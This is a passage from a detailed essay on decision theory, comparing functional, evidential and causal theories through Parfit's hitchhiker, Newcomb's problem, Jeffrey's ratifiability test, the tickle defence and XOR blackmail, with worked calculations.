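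Their argument works for a distant twin, who would go on running the actual function whatever kind of person the agent was, but it doesn't work for the driver. He judges the traveller herself, and if she had been a different kind of person, he would have judged that person. The traveller can therefore get her ride by following a rule that requires no impossible suppositions, such as the causal version of cohesive decision theory. FDT needs such suppositions to get the million in the twin case and to handle forecasts made before the agent was born, so a reader who cares only about the hitchhiker has little reason to accept them.

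### What else changes with the output

Even with a theory of impossible suppositions, an FDT agent would need to know how much else changes under each one. For example, when she supposes that FDT has a different output for one problem, she needs to know whether she may hold its output for a second problem fixed. Schwarz observes that if she may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different situation. But holding the second output fixed can also leave her with less money, as it does with the stricter predictor, where she ends up with $11,000. Choosing whole policies solves this for two observations within one problem, but it doesn't settle which problems belong together.

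The supposition also covers other people's choices. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So under FDT he has children and is miserable, while a man who follows CDT has none and is better off. One commenter objects that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way. Schwarz replies that he means a version in which the link between father and son is only probable. The causal cohesive rule avoids the result, because the son could not have affected his father by binding himself to anything.

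### When two processes run the same procedure

A defender of FDT might say that the father didn't compute the same thing, since he had different beliefs and a different life. The formula supports this, because the variable the agent sets, FDT(P, G, x), refers to her own probabilities, graph and observations, and no two people share all of those.

If we are that strict, FDT no longer gives the answers its defenders want in some cases. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a voter who can spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth and will receive $1,000,000 if she and nine others all vote. They say that in a group of FDT agents she votes, because the others will reason symmetrically. But the ten voters have different memories, so their inputs differ. Their outputs vary together only if arrows in the graph connect them appropriately, and the formula takes the graph as given. Judea Pearl showed how to infer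 the arrows of causal graphs from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done this for subjunctive dependence, and they call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* also admits that FDT lacks a full account of when two different algorithms are similar enough. FDT needs one because a predictor who runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent should still count. Levinstein and Soares maintain that what depends on what is clear in every case they discuss.

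It is clear in those cases largely because they stipulate it. They say that a reliable predictor's forecast depends on the agent's algorithm whatever method he uses, even if he only looks her up in an accurate appointment book. Yet they deny that the forecast depends on her algorithm when the predictor goes by eye colour, though he could also have an excellent record. Real predictors would often fall between the two. A driver might have learned, for example, that people who talk about promises in a certain way usually pay. They may talk that way because of how they decide, in which case a traveller who was going to refuse would have talked differently. Or their upbringing may have given them both the manner of speaking and the habit of paying, in which case the driver's record would look the same, but the traveller's decision would make no difference to how she talks.

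The calculators raise a more basic doubt about whether a machine's wiring determines which function it computes. Suppose a cheap calculator adds correctly up to 9,999 and shows an error message above that. Like any other calculator, it gives 7336 for 6288 + 1048. If those numbers had a different sum, would the calculator show it? It would if we describe it as computing addition with a limited display, but not if we describe it as computing another function that agrees with addition for small totals, and the wiring fits both descriptions.

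Some of this uncertainty doesn't matter when the stakes are high. Let d be the agent's probability that the forecast in the opaque Newcomb problem depends on her procedure and not on something like eye colour. She should take one box whenever d is above about 1 in 980, which is also the threshold for binding herself when the predictor may already have studied her. About the same probability is enough to make paying worthwhile for the traveller. But this reasoning requires the agent to spread her probability over several graphs, and the formula has only one. It also requires a fact for her to be uncertain about, and there is no such fact if the answer depends on how we describe the driver's judgement, as it does for the cheap calculator.

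## Ratification in evidential decision theory

Functional, updateless and cohesive decision theory all replace the standard rules of choice. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who gave EDT its standard form, wanted a smaller change. According to Joyce's *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?* (2007), he long held that decision theory should do without explicitly causal notions. But he came to think that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem was right, while EDT favours taking one. So in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he proposed that an agent should choose only ratifiable options.

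### Deciding and performing

Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) quotes Jeffrey's definition, on which an option is ratifiable if, "on the hypothesis that that option will finally be chosen", it is at least as desirable as every other. Jeffrey also put this as advice: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

The test relies on a distinction between deciding on an act and performing it. If the agent supposes that she performs A, the probability that she performs B instead is zero, so EDT has no value for B to compare with A. If she supposes only that she has decided on A, there is still a small chance that she will do B. She might have a stroke, or somebody might have drugged her. A change of mind doesn't count, because the supposition is about her final decision. Write dA for deciding on A, and V for expected value as EDT calculates it:

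```
A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,   V(A | dA)  ≥  V(B | dA)
```

For each option, the agent supposes that she has decided on it and updates her probabilities accordingly. She then compares carrying out the decision with performing a different act despite it, and rejects the option if some other act would be better news. Her probabilities already reflect what the decision indicates about the world, so only the further evidence from performing an act can affect the comparison.

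### Newcomb's problem under the test

Suppose the predictor foresees the agent's decision with 99% accuracy, and any slip between her decision and her act is independent of the forecast. If she has decided on one box, box B is 99% likely to be full whichever act she performs. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided on both boxes, box B is 1% likely to be full. Taking both is then worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

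If the predictor instead foresees what she actually does, even if she slips and departs from her decision, then taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, whatever she has decided. Taking one box is now ratifiable and taking both is not, the reverse of the previous case.

| She has decided on | The forecast tracks | Taking one box | Taking both | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
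| One box | Her decision | $990,000 | $991,000 | No |
| Both boxes | Her decision | $10,000 | $11,000 | Yes |
| One box | Her performance | $990,000 | $11,000 | Yes |
| Both boxes | Her performance | $990,000 | $11,000 | No |

A small change to the case moves it from the upper half of the table to the lower. Suppose the predictor's scan sometimes reveals a tremor that will make the agent's hand go to the wrong place, and let s be the share of slips that the predictor foresees and acts on. One-boxing passes if s is at least 1 in 990, and two-boxing passes if s is at most 1 in 990. So Jeffrey's test favours two-boxing only if the predictor foresees and acts on almost none of the slips. The usual story leaves this open, and it seems odd that the right choice should depend on what a predictor knows about tremors.

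### Jeffrey's second thoughts

Jeffrey met the same difficulty in a prisoner's dilemma, which Sobel works through. Two prisoners serve four years each if both confess and one year each if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. They are so alike that each regards his own choice as strong evidence of the other's. Under plain EDT, each therefore stays silent, expecting about one year instead of about four.

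Jeffrey thought the advice to stay silent was bad, and the ratifiability test seemed to correct it. If a prisoner's failure to carry out his decision would reveal nothing about the other prisoner, confessing passes the test and silence fails. A prisoner who has decided to confess is nearly sure that the other will too, so confessing means four years and silence means ten. One who has decided to stay silent is nearly sure that the other will too, but he could save a year by confessing.

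Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which anything that stopped one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably stop the other too. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma with a clone. A prisoner who has decided to confess would rather find that he had stayed silent, because the other would probably have stayed silent too, and they would each serve one year instead of four. Confessing therefore fails the ratifiability test, while silence passes. Jeffrey was still sure that confessing was the right choice, so he concluded that the test was at fault.

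According to Sobel, Jeffrey defended ratification in a 1981 paper but had given up on it as a general solution by the time he was finishing the 1983 edition of his book. Jeffrey writes there that the new rule gives the right answer in many of the troublesome cases "(alas! not all)", a parenthesis that Sobel takes to be a last-minute insertion. Sobel finds van Fraassen's variant far-fetched, since a stroke that silences one prisoner is unlikely to silence the other. But he thinks the case only has to be possible to count against the rule, and that seems right because the rule is supposed to define rational choice.

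Skyrms removes the dependence on slips with a different definition. He sorts the facts into acts and states K that the acts can't influence, and then scores each rival act B by its causal expected utility, using the probabilities the agent would have if she performed A:

```
A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

Σ_K Pr(K | A) · u(K, A)   ≥   Σ_K Pr(K | A) · u(K, B)
```

The same weights appear on both sides, so what the agent learns from a slip cannot affect the comparison. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, and in the prisoner's dilemma only confessing is, even when the other prisoner is a clone. But applying the definition requires deciding which facts the acts can influence, which is the kind of causal judgement Jeffrey wanted to do without. Skyrms accepts this, and says that once the facts are sorted in this way, the simplest way to find the right act is to maximize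 causal expected utility. An evidentialist who adopts his definition therefore has no obvious reason to keep evidential decision theory.

### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells tried to get the same results without changing EDT. He argued that an agent who knows her own mind already has the information that screens off her act. This information is a "metatickle", a proposition that describes her own beliefs and desires. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains the name with an agent who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the predictor has filled box B. Once she has noticed whether the tickle is there, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. Real agents don't feel such tickles, but Eells thought that a sophisticated agent always has a metatickle.

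Eells starts from the idea that a hidden common cause can affect a rational person's choice only by affecting what she believes and wants. If she knows what she believes and wants, her choice gives her no further evidence about the cause or its other effects. Numbers from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrate this in a case like the smoking lesion. Smoking is worth 1 to the agent and cancer is worth −10, and she puts her chance of cancer at 80% if she smokes and 20% if she doesn't. Under EDT, smoking has an expected value of −7 and abstaining −2, so she abstains. If Eells is right, she should notice her craving before she decides, and settle on a single probability of cancer, c, that doesn't depend on her choice. Smoking then has an expected value of 1 − 10c and abstaining −10c, so she smokes.

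Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, notes that the defence also assumes that the common cause doesn't alter the agent's decision rule. The defence would therefore not cover a gene that made people reason badly, and it might not cover a predictor who studies how the agent reasons as well as what she wants.

Ratification and the tickle defence both work by screening off. Eells keeps the original decision rule and relies on what the agent actually knows about herself, while Jeffrey changes the rule so that she supposes she knows her decision. Eells remarked that less sophisticated people should also be able to use a decision theory, and Sobel suggests that this may partly explain why a new rule attracted Jeffrey.

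Neither of them explained in much detail how an agent comes to know her final state of mind. Skyrms modelled it as a loop in which the agent begins with a probability for each act, works out which act looks better, and becomes a little more confident that she will choose it. Her changed confidence is new evidence about the prediction, so she recalculates. Khan reports that an agent who follows EDT and starts out undecided in Newcomb's problem ends up likely, but not certain, to take one box. The loop therefore doesn't bring her into line with CDT. Eells added time pressure to push her to a decision. According to Khan, Huttegger objected that an agent's haste is not part of EDT.

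Huttegger's own model lets the correlation between act and prediction fade as deliberation goes on, whichever way the agent is leaning. Khan's algebra shows why this leads to two-boxing. With the usual sums, an agent prefers one box only while

```
Pr(full | one box) − Pr(full | both boxes)  >  $1,000 / $1,000,000  =  0.001
```

For a 99% accurate predictor, the difference starts at 0.98. If it shrinks to zero, however that happens, it must fall below 0.001, and she then switches to taking both boxes.

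Huttegger grants, however, that it sometimes won't shrink to zero, and limits the remaining conflicts to agents who expect not to be "fully effective". Khan's example is someone who thinks the predictor knows more than he does about how he decides. A one-boxer will reply that this is simply Newcomb's problem. Neal's version of the problem excludes agents whose self-knowledge screens off their choice.

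Khan also finds that Huttegger's model doesn't reliably bring EDT and CDT together in other problems. In Death in Damascus, a woman can stay in the city or flee to Aleppo, and Death has very probably gone wherever she will be. Survival is worth 10 units of utility, and fleeing takes away 1. She assigns one probability to Death being in Aleppo given that she stays and another given that she flees, and she is indifferent when the two add up to 0.9. If the correlation fades by moving these probabilities towards each other at equal speed, their sum never changes, so she ends up staying if it starts above 0.9 and fleeing if it starts below. One version of CDT has her flee with probability 0.474, and Khan shows that she would reach this answer only if the two probabilities changed in a very particular way.

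Sobel's popcorn problem is a stronger objection to Eells, because EDT goes wrong in it even if the screening off succeeds completely. A woman in a cinema would like popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She also believes that a subliminal message flashes on the screen when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that she will almost certainly go to the lobby if and only if the message influences her. Going would therefore be excellent evidence of popcorn, so under EDT she goes. As she deliberates, she becomes surer that she will go, and so surer that there is popcorn. By the time her act provides no further evidence, she has already convinced herself that there is popcorn. Under CDT she uses the probability she started with and stays in her seat.

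Jeffrey's test doesn't help her either. Suppose she has decided to go. If a truck then hits her on the way, the accident is no evidence about popcorn, so going still looks better than not going, and her decision passes the test. Suppose instead she has decided to stay. If she found herself walking to the lobby anyway, she would suspect that the message was making her go and that there was popcorn after all, so her decision fails. Sobel's explanation is that Newcomb's problem makes these defences look better than they are. Taking both boxes pays more whether box B is full or empty, so an evidentialist reaches the causal answer as soon as she regards the contents as independent of her act. In the popcorn problem she also needs the right probability of popcorn, and neither defence gives her that.

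### When both options pass

Under EDT, an agent who is certain that she will take a $1 bill cannot evaluate taking the $100 bill beside it, because she gives that action a probability of zero. Evidentialists usually reply that nobody should be so certain, because a cosmic ray could strike her brain and make her take the other bill. Yudkowsky and Soares use this possibility to construct a further problem for EDT, called Cosmic Ray. There is a minute probability that a ray reverses the agent's choice between $1 and $100, and if she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An agent who nearly always takes the $1 regards taking the $100 as evidence of a ray, and so as a net loss of $900. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief that she nearly always does so.

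We can put both bills through Jeffrey's test, assuming that a ray is the only thing that could come between decision and performance:

| She has decided on | Taking $1 | Taking $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $100 − $1,000 = −$900 |
| $100 | $1 − $1,000 = −$999 | $100 |

Each option looks best if she supposes she has decided on it, so both are ratifiable. A rule that requires only ratifiability permits her to take the $1.

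An agent following EDT falls into the trap only if she is nearly certain that she won't decide to take the $100. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, she takes the $100 so long as her probability of deciding on it is above about nine in a million, so anyone with ordinary doubts about her own choices would avoid the trap. But an agent who starts below that figure has no reason, under EDT or under Jeffrey's test, to raise her probability above it. Under CDT she takes the $100 whatever she expects to choose, since her choice does not cause the ray.

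One could add a tie-break. Schwarz describes two that people have proposed for CDT, and an evidentialist could borrow either. She might choose, among the ratifiable options, the one with the highest expected value by her current probabilities. That keeps her in the trap, because those probabilities are what make the $100 look like a loss. Or she might compare the value of each option on the supposition that she chooses it. Deciding on the $100 is then worth about $100 and deciding on the $1 about $1, so she gets out. This second tie-break is sensible here, but it owes nothing to ratification. An agent who simply compared decisions, and never tested whether they were ratifiable, would also take the $100. (She would also take one box in Newcomb's problem, which is what Jeffrey was trying to prevent.)

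CDT can also lead to a worse choice when several options are ratifiable. In Skyrms's Nice Demon, a demon rewards the agent for doing what it predicted, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. She is certain that it predicts correctly, so both acts are ratifiable. If she starts out 90% sure that she will choose the first, its causal expected utility is 0.9 against 0.2 for the second, so under CDT she chooses the first and gets the smaller reward. Under EDT she compares 1 with 2 and chooses the second. Skyrms uses the case to prove that no coherent and continuous process of deliberation can make the two theories agree from every starting point. In other cases no option is ratifiable, which is a bigger problem for CDT than for EDT.

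### The hitchhiker in town

Once the traveller has reached town, she knows that the driver rescued her. If she has decided to pay, she would lose $1,000 by carrying out that decision and nothing by failing to, so paying is not ratifiable. If she has decided to refuse, paying by mistake would cost her $1,000, so refusing is ratifiable. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, it makes no difference whether the driver predicted her decision or her performance, because she already knows she was rescued and neither gives her further evidence about it.

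The hitchhiker could instead apply the ratification test in the desert, to a decision about what to do later. Whether paying passes then depends on what the driver predicts. Suppose he is 99% accurate. If he responds only to her decision, then given that she has decided to pay, paying is worth −$10,990 and failing to pay is worth −$10,000, so paying fails by $990. If he responds to what she will actually do, paying is still worth −$10,990 but failing to pay is worth −$990,000, so paying passes and refusing fails. In this second case she can approve of paying while she is still in danger, but that doesn't help her, because in town she will apply the test again with what she knows by then and get the opposite result, which the driver can also foresee.

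A binding works differently because it changes the choice she will face in town. If she has left the $2,000 deposit with a lawyer, paying is the only ratifiable option. If she has given her bank an order that she can't cancel, she has no options left to test for ratifiability. Jeffrey's rule only removes options, and without a binding it removes paying, which she needed the driver to expect.

In Newcomb's problem, adding Jeffrey's ratifiability test to EDT can create a need for precommitment. An agent following plain EDT already takes one box, so she has no reason to bind herself to doing so. If she adopts the test, and the predictor tracks her decision, she takes both boxes. Before the prediction, she would therefore pay as much as a causal decision theorist to bind herself to taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that, even with the test, she would still pay the blackmailer in XOR blackmail.

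## XOR blackmail

The tickle defence and ratification each give EDT a way to recommend smoking in the smoking lesion, so EDT's critics looked for a case that neither defence covers. Soares and Fallenstein proposed one, Evidential Blackmail, in 2015. Later writers mostly use a version about termites, called XOR blackmail. The 2017 workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives two reasons for preferring XOR blackmail to the smoking lesion. The lesion case needs an agent who is unsure of her own desires, and XOR blackmail is supposed to be immune to the tickle defence.

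### The letter

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he sent her a letter asking for it. He sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. The letter explains this rule. She has just received it and has to decide whether to pay.

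XOR, short for "exclusive or", joins two statements into one that is true when exactly one of them is true. The letter amounts to "you will pay me XOR your house has termites", which is false if she pays and has termites, or if she doesn't pay and has no termites. A predictor who never lies and never errs can therefore send it in only two of the four possible worlds.

| | She would pay if the letter came | She would refuse if the letter came |
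|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Soares discusses these four worlds with an anonymous critic in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked on FDT. Whether the homeowner would pay determines her column, but it doesn't affect whether she has termites, which determines her row. If she would pay (left column), the letter is good news because it means she has no termites, while an empty letterbox means she does. The letter is bad news if she would refuse (right column), since she then receives it only if she has termites.

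Yudkowsky objects to the name because a blackmailer normally threatens to harm a victim who doesn't pay. This predictor didn't put the termites there, can't remove them, and will do nothing to a homeowner who refuses. In retro blackmail, by contrast, paying stops a virus. The predictor in XOR blackmail is in effect selling good news to people who would pay for it, and a homeowner who would never pay gets a free and reliable warning about her termites.

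### Before and after the letter

Suppose the homeowner thought there was a 10% chance of termites before the letter came, and that the predictor is infallible. Under EDT, she now compares her expected losses conditional on each act:

```
Pay:     no termites, so she loses      $1,000
Refuse:  termites, so she loses     $1,000,000
```

She pays. But the comparison looks different if we evaluate the two policies before anyone has sent a letter:

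```
Pay if the letter comes:     0.1 · $1,000,000 + 0.9 · $1,000  =  $100,900
Refuse if the letter comes:  0.1 · $1,000,000 + 0.9 · $0      =  $100,000
```

Refusing is the better policy by an expected $900. *Cheating Death in Damascus* subtracts the $1,000 payment in every world, which would make the payer's expected loss $101,000, but a payer with termites never gets the letter and so never pays. Correcting this doesn't change which policy is better. Melas Kyriazi (2023), in *XOR Blackmail*, uses the same problem with damage of 100 and a demand of 10. Before the letter arrives, the expected loss is 19 under a policy of paying and 10 under a policy of refusing. Once the letter has arrived, a payer expects to lose only 10.

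The $900 is small only because the fee is small. In the original version, an AI system that trades on the stock market assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and an honest researcher sends it a message asking for $100 million. Under EDT, the system pays when it receives the message, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But a policy of paying has an expected cost of $100.2 million, while a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $600,000. The system that follows EDT pays $100 million in 996 cases out of 1,000, and in return it learns only that an unlikely scandal has not happened.

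The predictor need not be infallible. If he is right 99% of the time about both payers and refusers, a payer gets the letter with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, and a refuser with probability 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108.

| | Payer | Refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the letter | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| Chance of termites, given the letter | 0.1% | 92% |
| Expected loss, given the letter | $2,121 | $916,667 |
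| Expected loss before any letter | $100,892 | $100,000 |

Soares suggests in the MIRI exchange that even 51% accuracy would probably be enough if termites cost sufficiently more than the fee. It is enough with these stakes. At that accuracy, an agent who receives the letter has a 9.6% chance of termites if she pays and a 10.4% chance if she refuses. The difference is about $7,200 in expected damage, so an agent following EDT still pays the $1,000. She would stop paying only if the predictor's accuracy fell below about 50.14%.

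Paying is never the better policy in XOR blackmail, however accurate the predictor is. Payers and refusers have termites equally often, so a policy of paying only adds a $1,000 loss whenever the letter comes. In Parfit's hitchhiker, by contrast, a more accurate predictor makes it more worthwhile to be someone who pays, because travellers who pay survive more often.

### Two reasons to refuse

Under CDT, the homeowner's act can't influence whether she has termites. If t is her probability of termites after reading the letter, refusing has an expected loss of t × $1,000,000 and paying costs $1,000 more, so she can refuse without working out t.

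Under FDT, she refuses because a policy of refusing has the lower expected loss. She considers what would happen if her decision procedure output "pay" on receiving the letter, and what would happen if it output "refuse", without conditioning on having received it. Her output affects whether the letter comes but not the 10% chance of termites, so the expected loss is $100,900 if her policy is to pay and $100,000 if it is to refuse.

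Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking the CDT agent and the FDT agent, after each has refused to pay and found termites, what would have happened had she paid. The CDT agent answers that she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer, which implies that the infallible predictor made a mistake. The FDT agent answers that the predictor would have foreseen her payment and sent no letter, though she would still have had termites. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the CDT agent's answer as a symptom of what goes wrong with CDT in Newcomb's problem, but it does no harm here because both agents keep their money.

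Soares's critic found the case suspicious because the best strategy at the outset is never to pay, yet paying seems best once the letter has arrived, since someone who gets the letter and pays can't have termites. Soares denied that paying is best even then, because it has no effect on termites and is like burning $1,000. He then suggested that the homeowner reason as if she might be in a contradictory world that exists only in the predictor's imagination. The predictor imagines her with a letter and no termites to see what she would do. By refusing, she makes that world inconsistent with the predictor's rule, so he never brings it about.

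This is an odd thing for her to believe about herself, and the argument doesn't depend on it. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a refuser without termites can sometimes get a letter without contradiction. Soares's remark about burning money is the ordinary causal argument, and anyone who accepts that argument can refuse after updating on the letter. The comparison of policies is a separate argument, which an evidentialist can also use.

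### An evidentialist who wants to refuse

Suppose the homeowner follows EDT and knew last week that the predictor was considering her case. She could foresee that she would pay if a letter came. Being bound to refuse would have lowered her expected loss from $100,900 to $100,000, so she would have paid up to $900 for that. With the 99% accurate predictor she would have paid up to $892, and the trading system in the original version would have paid up to $99.6 million.

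The offer keeps its value after the predictor has posted the letter, as long as she hasn't found out whether it came. Until then, binding herself gives her no evidence about whether she has termites. She could get the same result by asking a neighbour to burn her post unread, much as an EDT agent pays not to see into box B.

Once she has read the letter, her preference reverses. Last week she wanted to stop herself from paying the predictor. Now, if she has bound herself and someone offers to release her, she would pay up to $999,000 for the release, because paying the predictor would then show that she has no termites. Neither the termites nor her aims have changed, but she has learned that the letter came.

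She can avoid the reversal and still reason evidentially, if she applies EDT to policies without updating. From her prior, the probability of termites is 10% conditional on either policy, so neither policy is good or bad news about the house. She refuses, because refusing is $900 cheaper. We can therefore vary the kind of reasoning and the updating separately:

| | Updates on the letter | Judges policies from the prior |
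|---|---|---|
| Evidential reasoning | Pays | Refuses |
| Causal reasoning | Refuses | Refuses |

The homeowner pays only if she combines evidential reasoning with updating on the letter, because the letter depends on both the termites and the forecast of her choice, which are otherwise unrelated. Suppose a college admits only applicants who are good at mathematics or music, and the two talents are unrelated in the population. Among its students, being bad at mathematics is strong evidence of being musical, but a student can't improve her violin playing by failing algebra. Homeowners who receive the letter are selected in a similar way, and an EDT agent who pays is like a student who fails algebra to become more musical.

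Blaming updating alone doesn't explain Sobel's popcorn problem, even though dropping updating also saves the hitchhiker. The woman in the cinema has observed nothing that she could decline to update on, and going to the lobby is already good evidence of popcorn under her prior, so an updateless evidentialist goes to the lobby too. Blaming evidential reasoning alone doesn't work much better for anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay, because a CDT agent who updates dies in the desert.

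A reader's response to the letter should therefore depend on what she already accepts. *Can you control the past?* argues that CDT gives the wrong answer for deterministic twins, who are bound to make the same choice. Someone persuaded by that argument won't go back to CDT because of the termite letter. She could instead assess policies evidentially, which lets her cooperate with her twin and also keep her $1,000. But she would then have to leave $1,000 behind when she can see that box B is full, which an ordinary evidentialist considers a mistake.

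### Ratifying a refusal

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that ratification doesn't help an EDT agent here, because "she pays up even if she knows she is going to pay up." They give no calculation, but it is easy to supply one using Jeffrey's definition of a ratifiable option. As in Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what the predictor predicts.

Suppose first that the blackmailer infallibly predicts what the agent finally does, even if she fails to act as she decided. Once she has the letter, there are no termites if she pays and there are termites if she refuses, whatever she decided, so only paying is ratifiable.

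Suppose he predicts her decision infallibly, and any slip in carrying it out is independent of his prediction. If she has decided to pay, the letter shows that she has no termites. Carrying out that decision would lose her $1,000 and failing to would lose her nothing, so paying is not ratifiable. If she has decided to refuse, the letter shows that she has termites. Paying by mistake would only add $1,000 to her loss, so refusing is ratifiable.

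| She has decided to | The forecast tracks | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Her act | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Yes |
| Refuse | Her act | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | No |
| Pay | Her decision | −$1,000 | $0 | No |
| Refuse | Her decision | −$1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 | Yes |

There are also cases in between. Let s be the share of slips that the predictor foresees and takes into account. If she has decided to pay but somehow refuses, her chance of termites given the letter is

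```
0.1 · s / (0.1 · s + 0.9 · (1 − s))
```

Paying passes the test when this is at least 0.001, which requires s to be at least about 1 in 112. By a similar calculation, refusing passes only if s is at most about 1 in 9,000. Between those values, neither option is ratifiable. The gap arises because the homeowner initially thought a sound house was nine times as likely as an infested one.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the case as they state it. They stipulate that the letter is true, and the letter is about what its recipient will do, so the forecast has to match her act. Their conclusion doesn't hold for every fallible predictor. If the predictor had studied only her character and knew nothing about possible slips, refusing would be the only ratifiable option.

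*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes a similar claim about ratification but limits it to cases where a bad decision correlates perfectly with a good outcome. That condition is too weak if "decision" has Jeffrey's sense, because the outcome must also correlate perfectly with the act. In the lower half of the table, deciding to pay correlates perfectly with having no termites among people who get the letter, but paying is still not ratifiable.

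Skyrms's causal definition of ratifiability recommends refusing in all these cases, since it gives the termites the same probability when comparing the two acts.

### Knowing one's own mind

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the tickle defence does not help, because an EDT agent would pay even with perfect self-knowledge. Unlike the lesion, the termites do not affect what the agent wants. Her choice is evidence about them only because the letter depends on both the termites and the forecast of her choice.

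If the predictor is infallible, nothing she learns about herself can remove this evidence while she is still unsure what she will do. Suppose she learns some fact F that leaves some chance of each act. Since the forecast matches her act with probability 1, it also matches with probability 1 given F. Paying therefore still shows that he forecast payment and, since she has the letter, that she has no termites.

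The same argument applies to Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, so it doesn't show anything special about the letter. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces the Damascus paper, claims that EDT can't be modified to avoid XOR blackmail in the ways that it can be modified to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. That may be so, but much of the argument's force comes from assuming a perfect predictor.

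Self-knowledge sometimes helps the homeowner when the predictor is fallible. Suppose he bases his 99% accurate forecasts on a personality test, and she has seen her own result, so she knows what he forecast. If he forecast payment, the letter shows that she has no termites, and if he forecast refusal, it shows that she has them. Either way, her choice gives her no further evidence about termites, so she keeps her $1,000.

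An EDT agent pays as long as her probability of termites is more than 0.001 higher if she refuses than if she pays. For the 99% accurate predictor, the difference starts at about 0.916. If it shrank toward zero during deliberation, as correlations do in Huttegger's model, she would eventually refuse. The woman in the cinema needs to end up with an accurate probability of popcorn, but the EDT agent wouldn't need an accurate probability of termites, because refusing is $1,000 better whenever that probability is the same either way.

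Yudkowsky and Soares mention one other way to stop an EDT agent from paying, which is to make her so certain of refusing that she can't evaluate paying. They agree with Joyce that this can't rescue EDT. If we have to work out the right act ourselves and convince the agent that she will do it, her decision theory hasn't identified the right act.

### Could paying be right?

An evidentialist can also accept that she should pay. She has the letter, and she knows that everyone who gets one from an infallible predictor and pays has a sound house, while everyone who gets one and refuses has termites. She doesn't believe that paying would make her house sound, so she isn't repeating the mistake of the college student who thought that failing algebra would make her musical. She considers the worlds where she pays, given everything she has learned, and in those worlds she loses only $1,000.

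The reply that paying doesn't remove termites won't move her. One-boxers have heard the same about box B, and they still take one box. If the causal argument begs the question there, it is hard to see why it should be decisive here. (It is a further matter whether we should compare payers and refusers among those who get letters or among all homeowners.)

This is a fair answer to a causal theorist, but the evidentialist also has to answer her earlier self, who would have paid $900 to prevent the payment. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* offers a possible answer while discussing a related kind of updating, on evidence about one's own place in the world. It argues that losses that are certain from an earlier point of view don't matter to an agent who never occupied it. It also accepts that an agent should change herself so that she no longer updates on what she learns later.

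In XOR blackmail, this argument defends a homeowner who first learns of the predictor when she opens the letter, because she never had the chance to consider a policy for dealing with him. It doesn't defend a homeowner who knew about him last week and could have committed herself not to pay, though she can agree that she should have done so. An evidentialist who accepts this argument pays when the first letter surprises her, then commits herself not to pay if another arrives.

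A commenter on *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem* defends EDT differently, by comparing blackmail to a violent attack. The commenter argues that attackers could equally single out people who follow CDT, and that ransomware victims often pay and believe they are better off for it. But the predictor writes to people who would pay, whatever their reasons, rather than to people who follow a particular theory. The ransomware comparison also fails, because those victims pay to recover their files, while the homeowner gets nothing for her payment.

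Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests that EDT's advice could depend on how the predictor works. If the predictor forecasts the homeowner's choice by simulating her, she can't tell whether she is the real homeowner or the simulation. Treutlein argues that this uncertainty makes her reasoning "more updateless".

How far this helps her depends on how she should reason about where she is. Suppose the infallible predictor always runs one simulation in which she reads the letter, and she cares only about the real house. On one view, she has learned only that somebody in her position is reading a letter, which was certain with or without termites. Her probability of termites therefore remains 10% whichever act she considers, and she refuses. On a rival view, she should give more weight to worlds that contain more readers like her. If she pays, there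 are two readers when the house is sound and one when it has termites, so her probability of termites is 0.1/1.9, or about 5%. If she refuses, the counts are reversed and the probability is 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. She therefore still pays. Both calculations assume that the simulation is conscious.

### A case without a predictor

Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge that EDT recommends managing the news, but that their Torture case supports it more strongly. In that case, a captive named John sees a red light, which is a 90% reliable sign of torture, and can pay $1 to make any later light red. John only has to believe that he makes the same decision whenever he sees red, so the case needs no exotic predictor. He also tampers with the signal himself, whereas the homeowner in XOR blackmail only responds to one.

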